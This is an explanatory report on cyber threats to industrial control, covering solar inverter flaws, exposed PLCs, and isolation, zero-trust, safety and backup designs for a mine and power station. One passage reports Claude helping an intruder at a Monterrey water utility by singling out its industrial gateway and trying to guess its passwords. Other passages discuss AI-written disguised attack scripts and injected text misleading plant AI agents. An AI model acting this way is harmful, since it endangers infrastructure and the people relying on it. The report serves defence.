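Forescout studied six of the largest inverter makers and found 46 new flaws in products and services from Sungrow, Growatt and SMA. It found nothing significant at Huawei, Ginlong Solis or GoodWe, but it had limited time and lacked test accounts for some of them. Sungrow, Growatt and SMA had supplied inverters for about 740, 300 and 132 GW respectively, which together equal roughly 40 percent of the world's present solar capacity. An intruder could probably control much less, because these cumulative totals may include equipment that owners have since replaced, and many large solar farms don't use the makers' cloud services. Forescout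 also cautions that flaws in the cloud services alone don't automatically give full control of the inverters.

Forescout also reviewed earlier reports of flaws in solar equipment and attacks on it. Most concerned monitoring products or cloud services, and few concerned inverters. This may partly reflect where researchers look, since a flaw in a cloud service affects far more equipment than access to one inverter does.

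### How much solar power could disturb a grid

The grid of continental Europe has enough emergency reserve to cover a sudden loss of 3 GW. Forescout cites a calculation by Dabrowski and colleagues that a sudden change of 4.5 GW would push the grid's frequency from 50 hertz to below 49, at which point operators have to cut off some customers. It also cites an estimate that an attacker would need to control about 536,000 household inverters to cause such a change. Europe had 269 GW of solar capacity at the end of 2023, so 4.5 GW is less than 2 percent of that.

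Several companies could control that much power. *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), a study the trade body SolarPower Europe commissioned from the consultancy DNV, found that seven manufacturers each had the potential to manipulate more than 10 GW remotely in 2023, according to pv magazine. pv Europe names them as Huawei, Sungrow, SMA, SolarEdge, Goodwe, Fronius and Growatt. The list includes both European and Chinese companies, so buyers can't avoid this dependence just by choosing a manufacturer from another country.

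| Quantity for Europe | Gigawatts |
|---|---|
| Sudden loss the continental grid can absorb | 3 |
| Sudden change that would force operators to cut off customers | 4.5 |
| Control that an industry official says could cause major disruption | About 10 |
| Capacity that each of seven makers could manipulate | More than 10 |
| Capacity with hardware from a few Chinese makers | More than 220 |

The 10 GW in the third row and the 220 GW come from DW's *Why the EU sees Chinese solar tech as a major security risk* (2026). The official is Christoph Podewils of the European Solar Manufacturing Council, whose members would gain from restrictions on Chinese inverters. His figure is a rough claim about serious disruption, so it doesn't contradict the calculated 4.5 GW.

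All these comparisons use capacity, but an attacker can switch off only the power the panels are producing at the time. If a maker's 10 GW of inverters were running at 30 percent of capacity, switching them all off would remove 3 GW, which the reserve could cover. Switching them off at night would remove nothing, but an attacker could wait for a sunny day.

Ulbig thinks coordinating access to enough plants at once would be "tricky", and DW knows of no case of anyone using Chinese-made inverters to shut down part of a European grid. The known intrusions are smaller. In 2024, attackers with stolen logins claimed to have reached the solar monitoring screens of 22 customers of a Lithuanian energy company, including two hospitals. The same year, attackers hijacked 800 monitoring devices at Japanese solar facilities, apparently without meaning to disrupt generation.

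### AI in the control loop

Dragos' *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026) is one of the few accounts of how far owners have let AI make decisions. Robert Lee, who runs Dragos, an OT security company, writes that machine learning has helped with forecasting and modelling for years while people made the critical decisions. He now sees serious discussions and some early deployments of AI agents that make decisions in battery, solar and wind farms and in mining.

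Lee names no sites and gives no numbers. He lists these industries separately and doesn't describe an AI system that runs both generation and mining. The published accounts of Yimin, the Chinese mine with 100 driverless trucks, describe the trucks but not generating units. Dragos sells the OT monitoring that Lee recommends, so he has a reason to stress the danger, but he also has early information from his customers' plans that few outsiders have.

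Lee also warns that an AI supplier might go bankrupt, or a buyer might close it down, and every plant that used its service would lose it at once. Reliability calculations rarely include this dependence. Lee advises owners to keep the ability to run their plants without AI.

The number of driverless trucks is a poor measure of AI control, because driving a pre-defined course involves few decisions about how to run the mine. The University of Sydney describes a decade-plus research partnership with Rio Tinto that uses machine learning and other methods to work towards "fully-autonomous integrated mining operations". Such a system would resemble the example site's central controller much more closely than driverless trucks do, but the university presents it as a research goal.

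### Controllers open to the internet

Companies connect their inverter cloud services to the internet deliberately, but many PLCs are open to the internet because of an oversight. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* reports that from September to November 2025, the network company Cato Networks counted 14,426 internet addresses in 70 countries that received automated requests in Modbus, a common industrial protocol. More than 235,000 requests were to read data, or about 16 per address, and all the attempts to change values came from one machine. These figures show how widely people are searching for exposed PLCs, but not how many there are, because a request can be sent to an address with no PLC behind it.

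CISA and its partners are tracking a group, which they believe has links to Iran, that has attacked PLCs in American water systems, energy facilities and government buildings since at least March 2026. The attackers install the manufacturer's own configuration program and use it to connect to PLCs that accept the connection, so they don't need a software flaw. The FBI found that they had copied the PLCs' project files and changed the data on operators' screens. Booz Allen's laboratory test only suggested that an intruder could falsify screens in this way. In early August, suspected Iranian hackers reportedly attacked water systems in several states, and Infosecurity Magazine thinks these attacks are probably connected.

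On 19 August 2026, five American agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) that unnamed attackers were looking for poorly protected PLCs and using AI to write scripts disguised as monitoring tools. The targeted models include versions built for safety systems. The agencies think the attackers are mainly exploring networks and testing methods in preparation for later disruption. They list energy, but not mining, among the most targeted sectors.

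The agencies also warn that owners may not know their PLCs are exposed, especially when a contractor has set up remote access. Such an owner could honestly but wrongly answer in a survey that none of the site's equipment is open to the internet.

AI models can also point attackers to central equipment. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker broke into the office network of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and used Anthropic's Claude for much of the technical work. Help Net Security reports that the attacker was looking for data to steal until Claude identified the utility's industrial gateway as a valuable target. Claude then tried to guess the gateway's passwords and failed. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos* reports that the attacker had no earlier plan to attack operational technology. Owners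 therefore can't assume that intruders looking for something else will overlook a gateway.

### Why the attack counts differ

*2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026) counted 57 cyber attacks with physical consequences in 2025, down from 76 in 2024. Ginter works for Waterfall, which sells protective equipment for OT networks, and the other two run the incident database ICS STRIVE. All three include only deliberate, publicly known attacks that they are confident about. An attack on office computers counts if it stopped production. Only seven of the 57 attacks were in oil and gas, water, electric power, or metals and mining.

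Ginter and colleagues acknowledge that their count is low. They left out the December 2025 attack in Poland as a near miss, but the turbine stoppage there would arguably meet their criteria. CERT Polska explained the stoppage five months after their report.

Other organisations report very different numbers, mostly because they count different things. The Dragos figure in the table comes from Brief Glance's summary, *Dragos Identifies Three New Threat Groups as OT Cyberattacks Escalate*.

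| Who counted | What they counted | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ginter and colleagues | Public attacks with physical consequences | 2025 | 57 |
| Kaspersky, cited by Help Net Security | Attacks on industrial organisations | April to June 2026 | About 40 |
| Dragos, cited by Brief Glance | Organisations affected by ransomware | 2025 | 3,300 |

The reported trends also differ. According to Brief Glance, Dragos found that ransomware attacks rose by 49 percent in 2025, while Ginter and colleagues' count of ransomware attacks with physical consequences fell from 45 to 23. Both can be right if more organisations suffered ransomware but fewer attacks stopped production, or if fewer victims disclosed the stoppages.

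Peterson (2026), in *Number of cyber incidents with a physical impact down in 2025*, warns against reading much into percentages based on such small numbers. Ginter and colleagues report that attacks by governments and hacktivists, who attack for political reasons, doubled from 7 to 14. Peterson counts the two groups separately and finds that government attacks fell from 6 to 3 while hacktivist attacks rose from 1 to 11.

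A simple calculation supports his caution. If attacks happen independently at a steady rate, the difference between two yearly counts has a standard deviation of about the square root of their sum. For 76 and 57, that is √133, or about 11.5. The fall of 19 is about 1.6 times that, and a change at least that large in either direction would occur by chance roughly one time in ten. For the rise from 7 to 14, the chance is nearly one in five.

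For central control, the number of sites each attack stopped would be more useful than the number of attacks. Last year's edition reported a 146 percent increase in affected sites for 2024, but Peterson notes that three attacks, which affected 600, 200 and 156 sites, accounted for most of it. He approves of the new edition's decision to leave the number out. It was a misleading measure of the trend, but the uneven distribution is still useful, because an owner with many sites needs to know how often one attack stops hundreds of them. It would also help to know what those sites shared. That information is becoming scarcer, since 65 percent of the public reports on the 2025 attacks don't explain how the attack affected operations.

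### Measuring dependence on one controller

Surveys of owners could fill some of these gaps, but many cover other topics. ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid* mentions a survey in which 97 percent of staff at energy, oil and gas companies were concerned that attacks could shut down operations. This measures worry, and staff at a well-protected plant may worry more because they understand the danger better.

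Owners who answer a survey may also differ from those who don't. Suppose 300 of 1,000 owners keep their control networks separate from their office networks. If 40 percent of those owners answer but only 10 percent of the others do, 120 of the 190 answers will come from owners with separate networks. That is 63 percent, more than twice the true share. A security company that surveys its own customers could easily get a sample like this.

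Expert opinion can suggest the opposite. In TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*, the analyst Paddy Harrington says many OT networks have hardly any protection beyond an equipment list and an assumed separation from other networks. Lee similarly writes that too many organisations fail to monitor their OT. Both see many companies, but neither gives a percentage, and companies tend to call in security experts when something is wrong.

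Even an accurate survey of network separation would not measure dependence on one controller. Fifty 20 MW power plants may each have a separate network with its own firewall and still share an administrator account. Their owner could truthfully report that the networks are separate, although anyone who stole that account could stop all 1,000 MW.

A better survey would therefore ask how many megawatts, trucks or fans the most powerful user account can stop, and how long the equipment can run safely without the central system. It would ask the same about the most widely used program and the largest control room. Regulators could require owners to answer, which would remove self-selection, and could check some of the answers by inspection, since owners don't always know who can log in to their equipment.

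## How engineers isolate critical control systems

An owner who finds that one account can stop 1,000 MW of generation will want to reduce what that account can control. Engineers do this through isolation, which means limiting what one part of a control system can reach or command in another. They have recorded most of what they know about isolation in standards and official guides, which committees base on experience and consensus, seldom on trials. These documents are good evidence of what experienced engineers consider sound, but not of how many attacks a measure will prevent.

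### Zones and conduits

IEC 62443 is the main international series of standards on the security of industrial control systems. Owners who follow it divide a plant into zones, which are groups of equipment that need the same protection, and conduits, which are the connections between zones. They give each zone a target security level from 1, which protects against casual or accidental misuse, to 4, which protects against skilled attackers with large resources and knowledge of control systems. If the coal sales database shared a zone with the boiler controls, the owner would have to protect the database as heavily as the boiler controls or leave the boiler controls exposed.

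Zones can also separate equipment on the same Purdue level. The fan's PLC and the boiler's PLC both belong at level 1, but they don't need to share a network. If they do, a firewall between the office and the plant would not stop an intruder from moving from one to the other.

NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023) recommends firewall rules that allow connections only between neighbouring levels, so that a computer at level 4 cannot directly contact a device at level 2 or below. Owners' rules for outgoing traffic vary widely, and the guide advises making them as strict as the rules for incoming traffic. Otherwise, malicious software inside the plant may be able to connect to an attacker's computer for instructions.

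Engineers can also set boundaries within a single controller. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), a joint guide from five US government departments and agencies, describes separate read and write permissions for individual values in a programmable logic controller (PLC). A central controller could then change the target water level in a mine's sump but only read the level at which the alarm sounds. The guide also advises owners to design each zone so that its critical functions can continue without outside networks.

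Zones can confine the effects of a stolen password or an altered program to one part of the plant, provided the password doesn't work elsewhere. Permissions on individual values limit the harm from a mistaken request or from text that misleads an AI agent. Neither measure detects a false reading from a gauge inside a zone. Zones also contain a central controller less effectively than they contain an ordinary intruder, because the conduits between zones permit the controller's commands.

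### Buffer networks and one-way gateways

Engineers usually put a buffer network, also called a demilitarised zone or DMZ, between the office and the plant. Computers on either side exchange data only through servers in the buffer. For example, a plant computer might copy each hour's generation figures to a database there, and the sales office would read the copy without connecting to the plant. Stouffer and colleagues warn that owners must monitor the buffer closely, since an attacker who takes over one of its servers could use it to reach the plant's computers.

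The buffer also holds the jump host, a well-protected computer that all remote connections must pass through. An engineer at home logs in to the jump host with a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, and connects from there to the equipment. CISA and its partners strongly recommend this arrangement, partly because it adds a login check to old devices that have none. The jump host can record each session, and an owner can limit a supplier's access to an agreed maintenance period.

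An attacker with only a stolen password would then be unable to get in from outside. The jump host does not protect against false sensor readings or malware already in the plant. A jump host that can reach every zone also becomes, to an attacker, another central controller. An owner with a mine and a power station would do better with a separate jump host for each.

A one-way gateway, or data diode, is stricter than a firewall, which depends on rules that an administrator may set wrongly. A diode typically has a light source on the sending side and a light sensor on the receiving side, with no return path, so no setting can make it carry data backwards. Stouffer and colleagues give the example of a gateway between levels 2 and 3, which would protect the equipment at levels 0 to 2 from an attack on the levels above.

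The same gateway would also block set points from a central controller at level 3, so the owner has to choose between central command and one-way protection at that boundary. The gateway fits better between the plant and the office, or in front of equipment that the centre needs to monitor but not command, such as a fan alarm. There it blocks stolen logins, injected text and altered software arriving over the network, but false readings can still pass outwards and people can carry infected files in by hand.

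### Separate accounts and zero trust

Network boundaries help little if one password works on both sides. CISA's guide advises against any direct link between office and OT login systems. Many companies store their accounts and permissions in Microsoft's Active Directory, and the guide recommends a completely separate installation for any OT equipment that uses it. It cites Volt Typhoon, a group that US agencies link to the Chinese state and that has stolen Active Directory logins from office networks. If accounts were shared, such a group could use those logins to enter the control system.

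The same reasoning supports separate accounts for each site, as the shared administrator accounts at the large Polish heat and power plant suggest. But the central controller weakens this protection because it needs a working login at every site it controls. Separate accounts stop a thief from using one stolen maintenance password to get into both the mine and the power station, but a thief who copies all the controller's logins can still get into both. Limiting what each login can do therefore matters as much as having separate accounts.

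Zero trust is a security approach that checks who or what is making each request, rather than relying on where the request comes from. NERC's *Zero Trust Security for Electric Operating Technology* (2023) states the main idea as "Network location alone does not imply trust." Security staff also assume an intruder has already got in and try to limit how far the intruder can move.

CISA and its partners consider it neither reasonable nor feasible to apply office security methods wholesale to OT. Many old PLCs cannot check an identity, so Stouffer and colleagues suggest starting with computers at level 3 and above. Where devices can check messages, the 2026 guide generally recommends digital signatures over full encryption. A signature shows who sent a command and that nobody changed it on the way, and an expired security certificate is less likely to stop the plant if the messages remain readable.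 The guide also describes emergency access as essential, and suggests closely monitored accounts that operators can use when normal checks fail.

The US Department of War requires zero trust for its own control systems. Its *Zero Trust for Operational Technology* lists the activities required to reach a minimum level of zero trust, which is meant to prevent intruders from moving around a network. Owners may leave out an activity that doesn't fit their equipment if they document the reason.

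Zero trust makes it harder to use a stolen identity or impersonate a device, but it does not check whether a command is sensible. If the genuine central controller acts on false readings, or an AI agent pursues its objective in a harmful way, the resulting commands still carry a valid signature and pass every identity check.

### Compulsory rules for the power grid

Most of these documents are voluntary, but NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) rules are binding on companies in the North American bulk power system. CIP-005, which governs network boundaries, requires owners of the more important systems to define an electronic perimeter, record a reason for every permitted connection and block the rest. Remote users must connect through an intermediate computer, similar to a jump host, and prove their identity in more than one way.

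The companion rule CIP-002 classifies systems by importance, based partly on how much equipment a shared controller can affect. At a single power plant, a shared control system falls into the medium category if it could disrupt at least 1,500 MW of generation within 15 minutes. In a plant with four 500 MW units, one controller for all four would meet that threshold, while two controllers for two units each would not, provided that neither could affect the other's units. The rule therefore gives the owner a financial reason to divide control.

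The threshold also leaves gaps. A single control room running fifty 20 MW plants would control 1,000 MW, which is below the similar 1,500 MW limit for generation control centres. The rules are meant to protect the wider grid, so they don't cover a mine's fans or a 60 MW station with no grid connection, even if people underground depend on them.

### Why safety functions are independent

IEC 61511, the standard for safety instrumented systems, calls for enough separation that a fault in the ordinary controls cannot weaken the safety functions. As with backup controllers, the protection depends on the two systems failing independently. If the ordinary controls let a boiler's pressure rise too high once in ten years, and the safety system fails to respond one time in a hundred, a dangerous overpressure happens once in 1,000 years, provided the two failures are independent.

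Now suppose that 5 percent of the control failures also disable the safety system, for example because both use the same processor. The yearly chance of a dangerous overpressure becomes

0.1 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.006

or about once in 170 years, six times as often as before. An intruder who can command both systems makes the safety system worthless.

Supporters of separate systems argue that a stand-alone safety system is easier to test and certify because changes to the ordinary controls can't affect it. Stouffer and colleagues add that safety may require separate cables and devices, not just different settings on shared equipment. The 2017 attack on a Saudi safety controller strengthened the case for separation because the intruders reached the controller over a network.

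Supporters of integration reply that operators respond better when they can see safety readings on their normal screens. They add that technicians know their equipment better when they maintain one kind instead of two, and that with an integrated system a single supplier is responsible for making everything work together. When managers want data from completely separate systems, people also tend to add makeshift connections, which may be unprotected.

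Both sides have good arguments, but in the boiler example, the better screens and simpler maintenance of an integrated system would have to prevent about five in six of the dangerous pressure rises to offset the shared 5 percent. The result would be different if the shared fraction were close to zero, so a supplier of integrated systems should have to show how low that fraction is.

A one-way gateway can provide the most useful part of integration by sending the safety readings to the operators' screens and carrying nothing back. The connection for reprogramming the safety controller is harder to secure because engineers occasionally need it. Many controllers have a physical key switch for reprogramming, and Stouffer and colleagues advise leaving it on "Run" except during programming. If the switch physically blocks program changes, a stolen password isn't enough to alter the logic.

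An owner who finds an intruder in the safety network may still have to stop the plant. CISA and its partners suggest that shutting down early can limit the harm to financial losses. Shutting down is a poor option at the example site, so the safety systems on its boilers need especially good isolation.

### Physical limits that no command can override

A separate safety controller is still a computer, so it can be compromised too. Idaho National Laboratory promotes a method called cyber-informed engineering, in which designers identify the outcomes they cannot accept, then look for changes to the equipment that would prevent those outcomes whatever the computers do.

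A boiler's relief valve opens when the steam pressure overcomes a spring. Some steam turbines have a mechanical overspeed trip. When the shaft turns too fast, a spring-loaded bolt moves outward and releases the steam valves. Neither device needs a network connection or a program. The Department of War counts fuses and pressure devices among the safety systems closest to the physical process.

The laboratory had shown the danger in a 2007 test that wrecked a diesel generator by opening and closing its breaker out of step with the grid. Operators open and close breakers every day, so the harm came from the timing. A separate relay that keeps the breaker open until the generator and the grid are in step would have protected the machine.

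Physical limits are the only measure here that works the same way against a stolen identity, false readings, injected text and an altered program, because none of these changes the strength of a relief valve's spring. They still need inspection, since valves stick and someone with a spanner can disable them. They also act only when the equipment reaches a dangerous condition, so a relief valve would not prevent an orderly shutdown of all three units at the example site.

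The biggest weakness of mechanical safeguards for a mine is that they are much better at stopping equipment than at keeping it running. No spring can keep a fan turning without power. But the mine could fit a steel stop to the fan's air damper, the plate that controls airflow, so that no command can close it completely.

### Keeping AI outside the plant

In December 2025, nine cybersecurity agencies from seven countries published the most detailed official advice on AI in control systems. That advice, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), is also the source of the earlier table of Purdue levels. It recommends that the plant push selected data out to the AI system, and that the AI system have no lasting connection back into the plant. A model on a company server could then predict equipment failures without giving intruders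 a permanent route in.

The agencies give the example of a hypothetical system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. It has read-only access to plant data, and a person decides what to do with each prediction. The agencies list premature equipment replacement as the risk. A missed failure would be more serious, so the owner should also keep the ordinary vibration and temperature alarms.

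With this arrangement, an attacker cannot use a stolen AI system login or text hidden in a maintenance log to command a generator or open a breaker. The attacker can still copy data with the login, and hidden text or false readings can still lead the model to give bad advice, which a person may act on. The agencies recommend training operators to check AI output against other sources, including separate sensors and their own senses.

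The agencies are more cautious about AI that controls equipment directly. They advise owners to "limit active control of OT infrastructure by AI without a human in the loop" because of the safety risks and because AI may respond too slowly. Problems can also spread before operators notice them. Where an owner does allow active control, the agencies suggest points at which a person must step in, such as when a reading passes a safety threshold or conflicts with another sensor's. They also want logs to distinguish the AI's actions from those of people and other machines.

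Their firmest judgement is that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They reason that these models may not be reliable enough and can invent plausible but false information. Better models could weaken that argument but would not necessarily remove the danger from injected text.

The guidance is voluntary and reports no trials of AI in working plants. Its contributors include the oil company BP and several security vendors, including Cisco, Fortinet and Nozomi Networks. According to the agencies, current international standards for AI are mostly written for office systems and don't settle whether tools for explaining a model's decisions are good enough for OT. An owner who wants AI to run a plant therefore has no established standard to follow.

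### Objections to isolation

An air gap, which is a complete absence of network connections, does not stop every attack. Insiders, USB sticks, laptops that engineers connect temporarily and software preinstalled on new equipment can all carry an attack into an isolated system. The Department of War warns that an air gap can create a false sense of security, and CISA and its partners advise buyers not to accept equipment whose security depends on an air gap alone.

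This is a good reason not to rely only on an air gap, but a weak reason to connect the plant. Getting a USB stick into a mine is harder than logging in from another country. The owner can make it harder still by scanning every device before anyone plugs it in and checking the digital signatures on files. Someone also has to check regularly that the gap still exists, since a contractor may add a mobile router like the one that let the attacker into the smaller Polish plant.

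Isolation also makes patching and monitoring harder. Many security products must connect to their supplier's servers, which an isolated plant cannot allow. The 2026 guide recommends a server in the buffer network that downloads updates and passes them on. This keeps the plant's computers off the internet, but a faulty update can still reach them, so Stouffer and colleagues advise trying patches on a test system first. For old devices that have no patches, an owner can place a small security device on the cable in front of them.

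Monitoring needs similar care, because an ordinary network scan can knock an old controller offline. Engineers can instead inspect copies of the traffic without sending anything. In CISA's (2026) announcement of the zero trust guide, Brett Leatherman of the FBI said that state attackers establish themselves in OT networks partly because owners often lack the means to detect them early. Isolation can also help with detection. Control equipment tends to send the same kinds of message to the same devices all day, so an unexpected connection between two zones stands out more than it would on an office network.

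CISA and its partners warn that abruptly cutting connections during an attack may stop important processes or cause a safety incident. They advise security staff to work out with operators which functions can continue when cut off, and for how long. The example site's owner should know before an attack that the fans can run without the central controller but the driverless trucks cannot.

Human approval is too slow for emergencies such as the loss of a generating unit, so local relays should handle those under fixed rules.

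Operators can also start approving requests out of habit. CISA and its partners warn that false alarms distract operators, and advise owners to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real problems. Suppose the controller asks for approval 100 times a day, one request a year is harmful, and a checking program flags 99 percent of harmful requests but also 1 percent of harmless ones. The operator would see about 365 false warnings a year and probably one real one, and most people would soon approve everything.

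If only five requests a week needed approval, the same program would produce two or three false warnings a year, and the operator could take each one seriously. The owner therefore gains more by requiring approval only for a few dangerous actions than by requiring it for every action. This works only if fixed limits make the other actions reasonably safe without approval.

### The example site in zones

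At the example site, a practical design would keep the central controller but give it a separate login for each zone, with a fixed list of commands. The mine and the station would have separate gateways and jump hosts. A one-way gateway would send readings to the buffer network, where the office could collect them. A dispatcher would type in the day's generating schedule. Any AI model would use the copied data to generate recommendations for the dispatcher.

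The table assumes that a generating unit needs a load of at least 8 MW to run steadily, which is another invented figure.

| Zone | What the central controller may request | What local logic refuses | What the controller cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating units | Output of all three, and a stop for two of them | Output below 8 MW from a running unit | Boiler and turbine safety systems, and the stop control of the third unit |
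| Switchboard | Disconnecting or reconnecting the 37 MW of non-essential load | Leaving the running units with less than 8 MW each, or restoring underground power before examiners have cleared the mine | Fan and pump breakers, and the relays that shed load when the generators slow down |
| Fans | Starting a fan or raising its speed | Speeds outside the tested range | The stop control and the fan alarm |
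| Pumps | A target water level | A target above 2 metres | A separate high-water switch that starts the pump |
| Conveyors | Starting, stopping and changing speed | Starting a belt that a maintenance crew has locked | Emergency stop cords |
| Driverless trucks | Routes and stops | Routes into areas where people are working | Obstacle sensors and brakes |

A key switch at the station selects one of the three generating units, and the controller can never stop that unit. Programming each unit to reject a stop command when it is the last one running would not be enough. If an intruder sent the command to all three at the same instant, each would detect the other two running, and all three would stop. Operators would move the protection to another unit before maintenance.

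The 8 MW rule at the switchboard is meant to prevent another dangerous combination, disconnecting all 37 MW of non-essential load while three units are running. This would leave each unit with less than 3 MW, and they might shut down one after another. The switchboard would block any disconnection that took the total load below 24 MW until at least one unit had stopped. It would detect how many units were running through wires from their breakers, not from the central controller.

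With these limits, an intruder with all of the controller's logins could stop two units and most of the mining equipment. The relays would shed enough load for the remaining 20 MW unit to supply the rest, and the fans and pumps would keep running. False meter readings that caused the controller to stop one unit too many would have a similar result. A hidden instruction to silence the fan alarm would fail because the controller has no connection to the alarm.

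The site would still be at risk, because it would lose power if the last running unit broke down. Station operators would have to notice that the other units had been stopped unnecessarily and restart them from local panels. The zones are also no longer isolated if a shared mobile network connects them by another route.

The design keeps much of the benefit of central control, including fast load shedding and matching coal deliveries to generation. The owner pays for extra equipment and more complicated maintenance, and some restarts take longer because a person has to turn a key.

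Safety systems offer little protection against slow sabotage that uses permitted commands. An intruder could keep the conveyors stopped while sending the control room false readings of coal arriving, and the station would burn its stock in two days. Each command would be within the limits, so no safety system would act until the boilers ran short of fuel. The simplest safeguard is to have someone check the coal pile in person on every shift.

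## How engineers provide backup control and safe fallback

Isolation limits the damage a failed or hijacked central controller can do, but something else has to run the plant once the controller stops or its operators no longer trust it. The table lists the usual backups, from least to most independent of the main controller.

| Backup | What it survives | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Hot standby server | A broken server | A bug or password that both servers share |
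| Voting channels | One channel with wrong output | A program or input that all channels share |
| Second control centre | Fire or network failure in the first building | Shared software, accounts or copied settings |
| Diverse system | A software fault in the main system | Shared sensors, power or maintenance tools |
| Local automatic control | Loss of the centre and its network | A bad set point left behind, or loss of power |
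| People at the equipment | Failure of all automatic control | Too few people, too little time or lost skills |

A hot standby runs alongside the main server and receives a constant copy of its data. The main server sends it a regular signal, and the standby takes over when the signal stops. This usually takes seconds, so a hot standby protects very well against hardware failure. But the copying can also carry over software faults, as at FirstEnergy in 2003, when the backup server took over with the alarm program still stalled. If only the cable between the two servers breaks, each may treat the other as failed and start sending commands. An interlock prevents this by connecting only one server to the plant at a time.

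When redundant control channels vote on each output, the majority can also override a channel that is still running but producing wrong outputs. Voting gave much less protection in the attack on the Saudi safety controller because its three channels all ran the same program.

### A second control centre

Companies that operate the North American transmission grid must plan for the loss of a whole control centre. NERC's *Loss of Control Center Functionality* (EOP-008) gives them up to two hours to get a backup fully working, and their plan must include how they will manage the grid in the meantime. Once a year, they must time the changeover and run on the backup for at least two continuous hours.

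The main and backup centres must not depend on each other, so the backup can't receive all its data through the main building. The standard doesn't require different software or separate administrator accounts. Companies must include cybersecurity in the plan, but they can choose how. They must also have a process for keeping the backup consistent with the main centre, and a poorly designed process could copy a faulty or malicious setting to both.

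A company does not have to build a third centre to cover outages at the other two. It may go without a backup during an unplanned outage of either centre, or during planned work of up to two weeks. The version of AESO's *Loss of Control Centre Functionality* that takes effect in the Canadian province of Alberta in July 2028 makes a similar exception. Two weeks of planned work a year would leave a company without a backup about 4 percent of the time. An accident would seldom happen in that period, but an intruder could time an attack for it.

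A grid can tolerate two hours without its control centre because its power stations keep generating. Two hours is far too long for the example site's fans, because evacuation of the mine begins 15 minutes after they stop. A second control centre at the site could take over generating schedules and coal deliveries, but the fans need a local backup.

### How nuclear plants guard against shared software faults

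Nuclear engineers have worked on diverse backups for decades. *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems*, Preckshot's 1994 report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explained why computers had made such backups more urgent. With older analogue equipment, engineers could usually assume that any shared failure would come from a slow process such as corrosion or wear, but they can't assume this about software.

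An analyst divides the protection system into blocks, assumes that similar blocks fail together, and checks whether anything else would still protect the reactor in each kind of accident. Defence in depth, meaning successive layers of protection, may provide part of that backup. Preckshot lists four layers: the ordinary controls, the system that shuts down the reactor, the system that starts emergency equipment, and the displays operators use to monitor the plant.

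Engineers also use diversity. Preckshot distinguishes six kinds, based on differences in design, equipment, software, the people who built the system, physical function and measured signal. A boiler with signal diversity might have one device that cuts the fuel at high pressure and another that cuts it at high temperature. An intruder who falsified the pressure reading would still have to defeat the temperature device.

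NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024) allows a designer to rule out shared software faults by testing, but only if the tests cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs. A device with 20 on/off inputs has about a million combinations, which a rig running a million tests a second could cover in about a second. With 64 inputs, the same rig would need more than 580,000 years to test the combinations alone, without their sequences. Testing can therefore rule out shared faults only in very simple devices.

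A designer who relies on diversity must show that the diverse parts don't share power supplies, memory, communication modules, or engineering and maintenance tools whose failure could disable the safety function. This separation also helps protect against intruders, since an infected laptop used to program both systems could compromise both.

The guidance also covers equipment that acts when it shouldn't. The NRC warns that a partial response combined with a false report of success may be worse than no response, because operators take longer to understand what has happened. At the example site, a screen could show every pump running when only one has started.

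Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in eastern England, combines voting with diversity. A minister told the British Parliament that it would have a computer-based primary protection system and a non-computerised secondary one (Hansard, 1989). Wilson's diagram in *Writing software to control Sizewell B Nuclear Power Station* shows four "guardlines" and a voting stage in the primary system. Voting lets the primary system tolerate one faulty guardline, and the secondary system is there in case a bug disables all four.

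The operator still had to prove the software, even with the secondary system. In Hansard's *Sizewell B*, a minister says that nuclear inspectors would not consent to the software's use without an acceptable safety case.

More recent British designs also keep a backup that doesn't use computers. For the UK EPR reactor, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) wanted the designers to show that an added non-computerised safety system was diverse from the computer-based ones, and that the main protection system's network connections carried data only outwards. In the design for Rolls-Royce's small reactor, the hardwired protection system has a higher safety class than the computer-based one. ONR considers this a promising way to make the two systems independent.

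### The cost of a second design

A diverse system costs money to design, license and maintain, and it can slow improvements. *Common Cause Failure Evaluation of High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Shorthill, Chen and Lawrence, 2022) lists shared software failures and time-consuming licensing among the barriers to digital control in nuclear plants. These barriers may lead owners to keep ageing equipment. The analysis is also complicated. A commenter on the guidance told NRC that its process for deciding how much a system matters to safety was confusing and conflicted with other industry practices.

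Extra protection systems can also shut down a healthy generating unit. Suppose each system at the example site wrongly trips its unit once in ten years. With one system per unit, the site's three units would have about three false trips a decade. With two per unit, either of which can trip it, there would be about six. Requiring both to agree would nearly eliminate false trips, but one failed system could then block a necessary shutdown.

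The NRC has moved some way towards the critics' position. Its 1993 policy required a diverse means of protection whenever a shared failure could disable a safety function. In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, Dorman (2022) asked the commissioners to allow risk-based approaches, including designs with no diverse automatic protection. They approved the request with edits in May 2023. The new policy, reproduced in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Veil, 2023), requires a designer to provide a diverse means only if the failure is significant to risk and other measures are not shown to be adequate. Operators still need independent displays and manual controls, unless the designer can justify an equally safe alternative.

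The change is sensible where a failure would do little harm. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes diversity as protection against uncertainty, which engineers use more heavily as the uncertainty or the consequences grow. But a risk calculation needs a probability, and the NRC itself says traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely these failures are.

Diversity is also hard to measure. *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (Wood, Belles and colleagues, 2010) offers a way to score it, but the NRC warns that nobody has benchmarked the method and that it should not be the only justification for a design.

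The policy also deals with hidden design defects, not with intruders who trigger a rare bug on purpose.

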